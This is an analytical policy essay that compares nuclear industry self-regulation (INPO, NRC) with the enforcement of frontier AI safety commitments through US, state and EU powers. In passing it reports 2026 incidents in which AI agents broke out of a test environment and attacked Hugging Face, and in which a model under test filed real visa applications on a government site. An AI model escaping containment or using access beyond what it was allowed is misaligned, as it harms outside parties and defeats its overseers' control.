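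The evidence is only mild, because the scale measures how countries handle lessons from experience, not whether plants obey WANO. The researchers based the rankings on their own judgement of documents. South Korea has also had scandals over quality assurance and procurement, and good tracking depends on honest records. In China, Zhou and colleagues see a risk that plants will come to report in order to comply rather than to learn. Critics in the early 1980s saw the same danger in the NRC taking over responsibility for safety from the utilities.

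Zhou and colleagues say that members disclose too little about peer reviews for anyone to link the reviews directly to results, and they do not claim to have found a cause. No published study appears to have separated the effect of the regulator from the effects of ownership, language and resources.

WANO's Atlanta centre offers a way to test how much a national regulator matters. INPO runs the centre, which serves both US utilities and members in Canada, South Africa, Romania and elsewhere that answer to other regulators. According to INPO's chapter in the NRC's national report, foreign plants "volunteer" to follow the policy that sets how closely INPO watches a weak plant, while INPO expects US members to comply. If foreign plants left more of their weaknesses uncorrected than US plants with similar grades, the reviewers could not be the reason.

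Ontario would allow an even cleaner comparison. The province owns Ontario Power Generation, while private investors run Bruce Power, and both companies answer to the same Canadian regulator and work in English with the same regional centre. Comparing the two would rule out the regulator as the cause of any difference, and comparing Bruce Power with a private US utility would rule out language and state ownership. WANO and INPO have the records to make both comparisons, and they could publish the totals without naming a plant.

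## What threat stands behind frontier AI commitments

In the United States a company needs no federal permission to train or release a frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose systems, so officials have no equivalent of a reactor's operating licence to withhold. Companies have still made many promises about safety, and American and European authorities can penalise these companies in various ways. The value of a promise depends partly on whether breaking it would make one of those penalties more likely.

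### What the companies have promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to President Biden's White House, and eight more joined that September. They promised to test models for dangerous abilities before release, protect them from theft and share information about risks. They said they intended to keep these commitments until regulations on substantially the same subjects came into force. No such federal regulations followed. In October 2023 Biden ordered developers to report their safety tests to the government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

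In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea. Each agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. On paper this is the most demanding of the promises, because it could require a company to stop. But the companies set their own thresholds, and the agreement gives neither host government any way to enforce it.

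Frameworks such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework describe abilities that call for stronger safeguards, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. Each company judges whether its own model has reached a threshold, and it can rewrite its framework.

The latest promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

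Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, and to make sure they do not hack into other systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor would each check that this monitoring works and report to a committee of the company's board. The accord's text, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), adds that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

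Trump called the accord "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that it creates no legal duty, sets no penalty and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify how to test a model. So two companies could both keep the promise while examining very different things.

Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that on 3 December each signatory agreed to set up its internal team and hire an auditor by the end of 2026. By 31 January 2027 each would have minimum standards for its internal controls and would "aim" to have its board committee review compliance.

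This makes the accord easier to check, much as the 1986 deadline did for the accreditation of nuclear training programmes. But the White House, unlike the NRC in 1985, named no consequence for a company that misses its dates. Hiring an auditor will also be easier for a company than delaying a product when the auditor tells it to, and the public may never learn that an auditor has called for a delay, because the auditor reports to the board.

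### Federal powers over one company

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has the federal power most closely connected to promises, because it enforces a law against unfair and deceptive business practices. A company that advertises a safeguard it does not use may be deceiving its customers. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can fine one for violating an order. In 2012 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had broken its privacy promises and accepted an order governing its future conduct. In 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating that order.

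The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). Two weeks later it sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands for documents about safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that the agency wanted some of their marketing materials and planned to seek testimony from top executives. The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC is comparing what the companies told customers with what they did.

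Even so, the law against deception only partly protects safety promises. A company can publicly drop a promise without deceiving anyone, as long as it stops claiming to keep it. The FTC would also have to show that a false statement mattered to customers. That was fairly easy with Facebook's privacy settings, but someone who pays for a chatbot to draft emails has probably never read the company's policy on biological weapons.

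It is also uncertain how far the current FTC would go. Lina Khan, who chaired the agency under Biden, said people should take reports of the investigation "with a huge grain of salt" because the current chairman has said that Trump decides what the agency does (*Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses constitution signed by AI leaders to self-police*, an ABC News report reposted by Formosa Deportiva). Khan is a political opponent of the administration, but the agency's record gives her some support. The lawyer Anthony DiResta explains in *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation* that the administration told the agency to review earlier cases that might burden AI innovation, and that the agency set aside an order against Rytr, an AI writing company. He also notes that the agency still pursues companies for deceptive claims about their AI products, and a broken safety promise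 could count as one.

The Justice Department can prosecute or sue. Jay Clayton, who leads the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that wrongdoing by AI companies would go to the department or to the FTC (CNA, *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*). MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) quotes him as saying of products that hack into websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." A court may not agree, at least in a criminal case, because the main federal hacking law punishes people who access a computer intentionally, and it is not clear that a company does so when its model breaks in without instructions.

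On 3 December the Justice Department announced guidance on how prosecutors should judge the compliance programmes of companies that build or use AI. The guidance emphasised limits on what automated systems may do alone, continuous monitoring and independent testing, according to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026). These overlap a good deal with the accord. After an accident, a company that had signed the accord but never hired an auditor would probably look worse to a prosecutor, while one that had kept its word might be treated more leniently. The NRC was similarly lenient towards utilities that fixed the problems INPO found. But leniency from prosecutors helps a company only if they already have a case against it.

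Securities law may matter more as AI companies sell shares to the public. A listed company that misleads investors risks action by the Securities and Exchange Commission and lawsuits from shareholders. Google, Meta and Nvidia already face that risk. Anthropic filed for a public offering in October, according to a photograph caption in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). As with the FTC, a company would face much more legal risk for hiding a broken promise than for announcing it.

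Congress can summon executives, demand documents and embarrass a company in public. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September, after the company's agents had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A committee cannot fine a company or take its product off the market, so its inquiries matter mostly because they can lead to a law. One bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, shares much with the accord, including outside evaluation, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

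### State laws

California does the most to turn a company's own promise into a legal duty. Since January 2026, its frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53, has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The law also bars them from making materially misleading statements about their compliance and requires them to report critical safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

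A developer that ignores its published framework is therefore breaking the law, even if it has deceived no customer and hurt nobody. But it may change the framework, and even withdraw a promise, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The penalty is also small for companies of this size. A developer with a turnover of $50 billion a year takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes. Even the average NRC fine was a heavier penalty. Each separate violation could bring another penalty, but it would take hundreds of them to matter much to such a company's accounts. The publicity of a state lawsuit would probably hurt the company more than the fine.

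New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has added a safety audit requirement, according to Crowell & Moring. Audits could make a targeted threat more credible, as NRC inspections do, because an attorney general can't act on a broken promise that nobody has noticed.

States also have general consumer protection laws. In October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under theirs, according to Engadget. A lawsuit goes further than the FTC's demand for documents, and the states don't need the president's approval to bring one.

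California may go much further. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations for the state to set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state could also order a company to shut a model down immediately in an emergency and could cap the use of AI to design its own successors. The shutdown order would be the nearest American equivalent to the NRC's power over a running reactor. But these are proposals, and even if they become law, an emergency power would do little about a company that merely neglects its testing. The NRC had such a power throughout Millstone's decline and never used it to stop the reactors.

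### The EU's fine and its power over the market

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose AI models since August 2025, and the European Commission has had power to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026. Companies whose models could pose what the Act calls systemic risk have to evaluate and secure the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents and examine a model itself. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also request that a company restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it, and fine the company if it refuses.

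For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the largest fine would be

0.03 × $50 billion = $1.5 billion

which is 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. Suppose that a quarter of the company's sales, $12.5 billion a year, come from the EU. The fine then equals about six weeks of European sales, so unlike the NRC's fines it would be a serious penalty by itself.

Losing access to the market could still cost more than the fine. If the company had to withdraw its best model for a year and a third of its European sales went to competitors, it would lose about $4.2 billion in sales, nearly three times the fine. It would lose less in profit, because it would no longer pay for the computing that served those customers, but some of them might never come back. A restriction also costs the company money every day until it satisfies the Commission, whereas a fine stays the same however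 long the fix takes. A restriction can therefore push a company to correct the problem quickly, as the wait for permission to restart did with nuclear plants.

The Act also gives voluntary promises some legal weight. If a company under investigation offers measures against a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer binding. The Commission also has to consider a company's commitments under the EU's code of practice when it sets a fine. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign but still has to obey the Act.

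It is too early to know how willing the Commission is to use these powers on a frontier developer. The powers had been in force for four months at the start of December 2026, and companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The Commission has imposed large fines on American technology companies before, including €2.95 billion on Google in a 2025 advertising case. But the Trump administration has threatened tariffs in response to European digital rules, which could make officials hesitate to take a leading American model off the market.

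The power to restrict sales in Europe also doesn't match the incidents of 2026 very well. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* describes the Hugging Face attack as a breakout from a testing environment. Hoefer describes a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there between May and August. Restricting sales would punish a company afterwards, but it would not stop the company from running the same tests in California.

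### Four questions about each power

| Power | Who holds it | What it can do to one company | Use by December 2026 | Does a broken promise make its use likelier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law against deceptive practices | FTC | Investigate, obtain an order, seek fines for breaking the order | Investigation under way | Yes, if the company misled customers |
| Hacking and fraud laws | Justice Department | Prosecute or sue | Task force and guidance, no known case against a frontier developer | Only indirectly, when prosecutors judge its controls |
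| Securities law | Securities and Exchange Commission, shareholders | Penalties and damages | No known case over a frontier safety promise | Yes, if the company misled investors |
| Inquiries | Congress | Demand documents and testimony | Yes, into OpenAI | Yes, but a committee cannot impose a penalty |
| State consumer protection laws | State attorneys general | Sue for penalties and court orders | Eight states have sued OpenAI | Yes, if the company misled consumers |
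| California's frontier AI law | State attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | No known penalty | Yes, if it broke its own published framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | State attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Begins in January 2027 | Yes, for the safety framework the law requires |
| Illinois's audit law | State of Illinois | Require safety audits | No known penalty | An audit could reveal the broken promise |
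| EU fines | European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover | Available since August 2026, no known fine | Yes, for commitments under the code or made binding |
| EU market restriction | European Commission | Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | No known use | Only if the broken promise leaves a serious risk |

The companies face many more possible penalties than the phrase "voluntary commitment" suggests, and most target the company at fault. The main weakness is that California's law and the law against deception, the powers most closely tied to a company's own promises, carry small or slow penalties. Europe's control over its market is the most severe power, but it depends on the risk a model poses. No federal official can order a company to stop training a model because it skipped a test it had promised to run, unless a court agrees that the company broke some other law.

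### Whether the federal threat is growing

Trump has promised never to "stifle" AI. His Super Intelligence Force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, on 15 October, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the accord's terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". A company that believes this policy is settled has little reason to fear a federal law before the next presidential election.

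The administration has also tried to weaken state regulation of AI. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House has since proposed that Congress override such laws without creating a new regulator, according to a summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Congress has not enacted this proposal. In July the FTC proposed a policy under which companies that alter a model's outputs to comply with certain state laws could be deceiving consumers (Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*). That policy concerns the accuracy of a model's answers, not safety testing, but it shows that the agency with the best federal power over broken promises has also been willing to threaten companies for obeying state law.

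The incidents of 2026 have pushed the other way. CNA reported in November that companies often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. After the visa applications came to light, the task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Clayton has spoken of making reports mandatory. In a poll cited by CBS News, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, and eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep it under human control.

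Officials had softened their tone by November. *American Recommendation to AI Companies to Report Cybersecurity Incidents* (title translated from Arabic), an article in the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News, relayed a Bloomberg report that the task force had urged agencies to limit companies' legal liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months so that they would report serious ones. A year of general relief would be far more generous than the NRC's leniency over minor violations. However, Bloomberg's source was an unnamed official, and CNA's account of a November meeting mentions protection only for operators of critical infrastructure such as banks and power companies.

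Emil Michael, the task force's vice chairman, gave a reason for wanting the public to trust the companies. Without a framework that gives Americans confidence, he said, "535 legislators" might write a law that "could kill the industry", according to Reuters' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. Utilities heard much the same warning in 1979. This time the warning came from an official who opposes new rules, and he raised the prospect of Congress acting only as a general threat. The threat is also less believable because Trump, whose administration he serves in, could veto the law.

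The companies' own calls for regulation are harder to interpret. The executives may expect rules and want to shape them, or they may welcome rules that hold back their competitors. In the second case, the prospect of regulation is no threat to them and would not induce them to keep a promise. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, doubts the companies are sincere. He points out that they are asking for safety rules while also seeking exemptions from antitrust law so that they can agree on limits to AI development.

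His suspicion is reasonable, but a company that slows down alone may lose customers, and companies that agree to slow down together may be sued. Crowell & Moring reports that private plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. At present, companies may face more legal risk for jointly promising to slow down than for breaking that promise.

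The general threat of federal rules has probably grown since the summer because of the incidents and the interest in Congress, but it is still weak while the president opposes such rules. A targeted federal threat is more believable after somebody has been harmed. Officials have said little about what they would do to a company that broke a promise but was lucky enough to avoid an accident.

The federal government also reveals little about what it expects from the companies. In June Trump set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release. Nolan (2026) reported in August, in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, that smaller AI developers resented the administration's decision to keep the scheme's framework private. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the White House to publish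 the framework so that Congress and the public could judge the government's oversight. Outsiders cannot easily say that a company has failed a review if they do not know what the review requires. The same objection applied to the NRC's watch list, though the public at least knew which plants were on it.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It promised instead to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and a roadmap for its safety work.

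Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the less careful ones set the pace and the world may become less safe. It also said that one company could not provide some of the safeguards its policy had required for more capable models without cooperation across the industry or help from governments. Government action, which it had hoped its example would encourage, had been slow to arrive.

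The pledge had no legal backstop, so no authority could make Anthropic keep it or penalise the company for changing its mind. California's law had been in force for less than two months, and it required Anthropic only to publish the new policy and justify the change. The FTC had no obvious case, since Anthropic had announced the change. The company did face some public criticism.

A penalty might not have kept Anthropic to its pledge. If it applied only to Anthropic, competitors would still have been free to carry on, which was the company's main objection. A company that expected to be penalized for changing such a promise might also never have made it. A utility that shuts a reactor for repairs knows that the NRC can hold every other utility to the same legal minimum, but Anthropic had no such assurance about its competitors. By its own reasoning, it needed a rule that bound the whole industry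 more than it needed someone to enforce its promise.

But this reasoning also makes the original pledge worth less. A company that pauses only when it is well ahead gives up little by pausing, and it doesn't need a pledge to do that. Anthropic could have foreseen in 2023 that competitors would probably carry on. It would also lose a great deal of business by stopping. Its stated reason and its commercial interest may both have influenced the change, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each counted. Anthropic never publicly reached the point at which the old pledge would have required it to stop, so we don't know whether it would have kept the pledge.

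Anthropic had also signed the Seoul commitments, but they did not stop it from changing its policy. Whether the 2026 policy is consistent with them depends on how Anthropic defines an intolerable risk. Britain and South Korea could ask for an explanation but could not require one.

Companies sometimes slow down without a pledge or an order. In September 2026 OpenAI delayed its newest model over safety concerns, according to the Associated Press. Its motive may have been caution, fear of another embarrassing incident, or a wish not to provoke regulators who were already investigating, and we can't separate these any better than we could for the utilities. In the same month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. This fits the reasons Anthropic gave in February, since a slowdown that bound everyone would remove its objection to pausing alone. Such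 a slowdown would also need someone with the power to detect cheating by a competitor and stop it.

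## Whether an INPO for AI could have force

An industry-wide slowdown of the kind Amodei wants would need somebody to check that every developer complied. The utilities set up INPO partly to check on each other, and companies, legislators and researchers have proposed several bodies to do something similar for frontier AI. The proposals differ mainly on whether a company could refuse to take part and who could punish a company that ignored the inspectors.

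Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw eight lessons for AI, four from aviation and four from nuclear power. They argue that voluntary safety initiatives can play an important role because the companies have the expertise and resources to deal with new risks. They make five recommendations to industry consortia and two to national regulators, and they want to avoid burdening companies excessively. INPO's record suggests that government's part will be harder to supply than industry's, because companies can form a consortium whenever they like, but only a legislature can give an official new powers over them.

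### What the Frontier Model Forum asks of its members

The nearest existing body is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its *Membership* page lists those four, Amazon and Meta as members. Members must publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing the risks of their models and provide evidence that their safety reviews can delay or suspend a release. They must also support outside evaluations and commit to funding the Forum for at least three years.

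INPO would ask whether those reviews had ever delayed anything. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) describes research grants, papers on best practice and an agreement to share information, but no inspections. The Forum's 2025 revenue was $3 million, less than 3% of INPO's budget.

The information-sharing agreement that the Forum's members signed in March 2025 covers weaknesses in models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities, and is the closest thing the Forum has to INPO's event reports. But INPO checks whether plants have acted on its most serious reports, and no such check appears in the Forum's annual report. INPO's peer pressure comes from chief executives who have to explain a bad grade to one another. Most of the Forum's six board members work on policy or public affairs, and a head of global affairs is in a much weaker position than a chief executive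 to make another company delay a product.

### A standards authority without government oversight

On 15 September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google to create an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three hoped to launch the body by early 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) relays reports that it would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Nobody had said what it could do to a company that broke its rules.

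The companies' model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices US brokerage firms. FINRA gets much of its force from the law. A firm that trades securities for the public generally has to belong to it, so expulsion can end the firm's business, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees FINRA's rules and penalties. An authority without government oversight would lack the source of much of FINRA's power.

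The companies apparently wanted that power at first. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-backed body in July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). According to Stan, a plan for federal oversight stalled when a draft executive order won too little support inside the administration. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should answer for its own products. If Meta stays out, the authority will have no obvious way to make it join.

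### California's voluntary verifiers

Supporters of private verification under state supervision point to California's Senate Bill 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. By January 2028 a state agency must decide what an auditor has to show to become an "independent verification organization", and how the state can suspend such an organization. Under the signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an auditor may charge a market rate to the company it assesses, but may not accept payment that depends on the result.

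The law does not require any developer to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit. State Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework" in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. He also presents it as a response to the federal government's failure to act.

The auditors do not have to tell the state what they find, either. Their annual reports cover their methods, funding and governance, not the results of particular audits. If an auditor discovers that a developer has been ignoring its own published safety framework, which breaks California's frontier AI law, SB 813 does not require anyone to tell the attorney general. In the equivalent case, INPO makes sure the NRC finds out.

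An earlier version of the law gave developers a much stronger reason to take part. According to the drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured somebody, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. The signed law says only that an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. It also drops a proposed state commission on AI safety. CIO Dive reports that Newsom signed a companion bill creating a state registry of AI auditors.

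### Binding federal standards

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants the government to do the inspecting. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026) proposes that Congress pass a law covering developers that have used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train a model and spend at least $100 million a year on training. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for their safety frameworks, and the required level of safety could not fall from one review to the next. This would stop developers from rewriting their promises at will, as Anthropic did with its pause pledge.

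Government examiners would check every covered developer from the start, because ARI sees no healthy market of private auditors yet. If one emerged, accredited auditors could take over much of the checking of whether a company follows its framework, but the government would always decide whether the framework was good enough. Auditors' fees would pass through a fund that the regulator runs, and no auditor could earn more than a set share of its income from one developer.

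ARI says its auditors would not be a "self-regulating guild", so its scheme is closer to an NRC with contractors than to an INPO. It gives inspectors far more power, but it could also bring back the problem of candour, because an examiner who finds an imminent danger must report it at once, and the finding can support an order to stop. ARI promises that no developer will face a penalty for a truthful disclosure alone, which should help with written reports but may not make an engineer talk freely to an examiner.

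The proposal also depends on the government hiring people who understand the models. ETV Bharat reports that industry insiders are concerned that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation lacks the money and technical expertise for this. ARI suggests special hiring and pay rules.

| Body | Does it inspect companies? | Must a company take part? | What can happen to a company that ignores it? |
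|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Yes, about every two years | In practice, because the insurer requires it | Pressure from peers, higher premiums, suspension |
| Frontier Model Forum | No known inspections | No | No published penalty |
| Planned Standards Authority | Perhaps | No | Not announced |
| California's verifiers | Yes, if a company hires one | No | Nothing under SB 813 |
| ARI's examiners | Yes | Yes, above the thresholds | Federal penalties, or an emergency order to stop |

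### Permission to run and permission to release

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The objections she collects include that AI has uses across the whole economy, that it is hard to detect, and that people disagree about its risks. She still thinks the comparison is useful, because learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. Much of that literature is about weapons and treaties, and the differences that matter for the INPO comparison are mostly more practical.

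First, AI developers have no equivalent of the operating licence. This barely weakens the general threat, since Congress can write rules for an industry whether or not its companies need licences. But it badly weakens the targeted threat, because officials have no routine approval to withhold from a developer.

A law could fill the gap by making a developer pass an audit before it releases a model. Suppose a new model would earn its developer $500 million a month, and a regulator could delay its release by two months, at a cost of $1 billion. Spending $50 million to correct what an auditor found would then be worthwhile if ignoring the finding raised the chance of a delay by more than 5 percentage points. A single $1 million fine in California would not justify that spending, even if the fine were certain.

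A release permit would also share the main advantage of the NRC's control over restarts. The developer would have to show that it had done the work, so the regulator would not have to prove that a model was dangerous. ARI's emergency order would be much harder to use, because it would lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court, and the court would require substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. But ARI also wants each framework to say when work must stop, including during disputes over whether a safeguard is adequate. Under that condition, delay would hurt the developer.

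Some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened during testing, before any release. ARI therefore counts a company's internal use of a model as deployment. In November Amodei suggested a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. He also wants the government to be able to block training or releases.

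ARI claims, without naming any cases, that the Trump administration is already "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If it is right, developers face something like a licensing requirement. But this would give a voluntary body little force, because a company cannot tell whether following that body's advice would help it get permission.

### Competition

For much of INPO's early life, a typical US utility had no competitors in its region, and a state commission let it recover reasonable costs from customers. It could often pass on the cost of a repair INPO wanted, and no rival would take its customers while the plant was shut. AI companies sell similar products to the same people, so a developer that delays a model for more testing may lose business permanently.

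Segerson assumed that meeting a standard voluntarily costs a company no more than obeying a rule. Competition can make volunteering cost more. Suppose meeting a standard costs each developer $12 million, and a developer that meets it alone also loses $40 million in sales. Volunteering alone then costs $52 million, so the company should wait even if the rule is certain to come.

Competition therefore weakens the general threat, because a rule that binds everyone may be better for a careful company than a promise that binds only itself. This is a good reason to take the companies' calls for regulation more seriously than Ferguson does. Amodei wrote in November, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." A targeted threat still works under competition, but it has to be larger because it must outweigh lost sales as well as the cost of the work.

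The figures exaggerate the problem if customers care about safety or a delay is short. Anthropic had recently delayed early training of its next model by six weeks, and *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that both companies pointed to their own voluntary pauses. INPO also kept its members after many states opened their electricity markets to competition. But Millstone's managers cut costs to the regulatory minimum because they expected competition, so competition can strain a company even with a regulator and an INPO in place.

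Competition also makes it harder to copy INPO's inspections. About a third of INPO's technical staff are on loan from utilities. An equivalent AI team might put a Google engineer inside OpenAI, where they could see its unreleased models, and OpenAI would reasonably refuse. Independent evaluators could do the job instead. In September Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators permanent access like that of its employees. Such evaluators would have less practical knowledge than a rival's engineers, and a company that let them in voluntarily could also ask them to leave.

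Antitrust law limits what the companies could do together. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that a 2014 federal policy on sharing information about cyberattacks is a useful model for exchanging technical warnings, but may not cover agreements on the pace of development or release dates. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, says the law does not prohibit genuine collaboration on safety. An AI body could probably circulate incident reports as INPO does, but it is much less certain that a committee of competitors could legally tell one company to postpone a launch.

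### What counts as a failure

Engineers can estimate the probability that a reactor's core will melt, and they can count unplanned shutdowns and broken safety equipment. AI has no agreed equivalents of these measures. The Forum has drafted a common scale for the seriousness of techniques that bypass a model's safeguards and is taking comments until 21 December, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure where the frontier is, which would make it hard to check any agreement to slow its advance.

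This weakens the targeted threat, because an official needs a defensible reason to penalise one company and not another. It would also make it hard to rank companies in front of their rivals or set insurance premiums. The general threat needs much less precision. For example, the attack on Hugging Face alarmed legislators even though nobody had graded it.

But INPO did not start with good measures either. Its first teams relied mostly on experienced people watching how a plant worked, long before the NRC colour-coded its findings by risk. At Davis-Besse, the numbers were falsely reassuring. An AI inspector could begin with easier facts to establish, such as whether a company ran the tests it had promised, who saw the results and whether anyone had the authority to delay the release. ARI separates this check, which private auditors might do, from judging whether the tests were adequate. The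 shortage of measures is a serious obstacle mainly to that judgement.

### Models that nobody can recall

A regulator with the necessary power could order a company to turn off a model it runs on its own computers, much as the NRC can keep a reactor shut. The comparison fails when a developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has downloaded them can keep using and altering the model, whatever happens to the developer.

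After a developer publishes a model's weights, a regulator could still make targeted threats, such as fining the developer or blocking its next model. But it could not stop harm from the published model, so inspection has to happen before release. The general threat of new legislation may even grow after a harmful release, since legislators would see that they could not undo it, but a new law would come too late for that model.

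David Sacks, co-chairman of the president's science and technology council, objects to imposing the cost of audits on smaller companies that release models. He calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large developers can afford audits more easily. ARI's thresholds exclude small developers, which addresses much of this objection. But as Ya Libnan notes, safety advocates worry about small models that users can download and strip of their safeguards. A light rule for small companies would conflict with a strict rule for irreversible releases when a small company makes such a release.

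### Contracts, lawsuits and insurance

Federal agencies could create a targeted threat without a licensing system by buying models only from developers that had passed an independent audit. Suppose a company with a turnover of $50 billion earns $2 billion from federal contracts. Losing those contracts for a year would cost it more in sales than the EU's largest possible fine of $1.5 billion. If the company knowingly lied about the audit to get paid, it could also owe three times the government's losses under the False Claims Act. The audit requirement would have little effect on a company with few federal customers, and officials who badly wanted a particular model might waive it.

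Liability could reach every company with enough assets to pay. Lina Khan argues that existing laws already cover "dangerous, unvetted or defective products". But a lawsuit usually requires an injured person and proof of what caused the injury, so it is a weak response when a company has neglected a test and nobody has been hurt yet. A court may also take years to decide.

The force of an INPO for AI would depend a good deal on how the law treats audits. The early version of SB 813 would have rewarded certification with protection in court, much as the NRC spared utilities a violation for minor breaches that INPO found and they corrected. But companies would have been paying the auditors who granted them that protection. The signed version avoids this but may discourage audits altogether, because a plaintiff can use an audit to show that a company knew about a fault it ignored. ARI would solve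 the problem by making examinations compulsory and giving no immunity to companies that pass.

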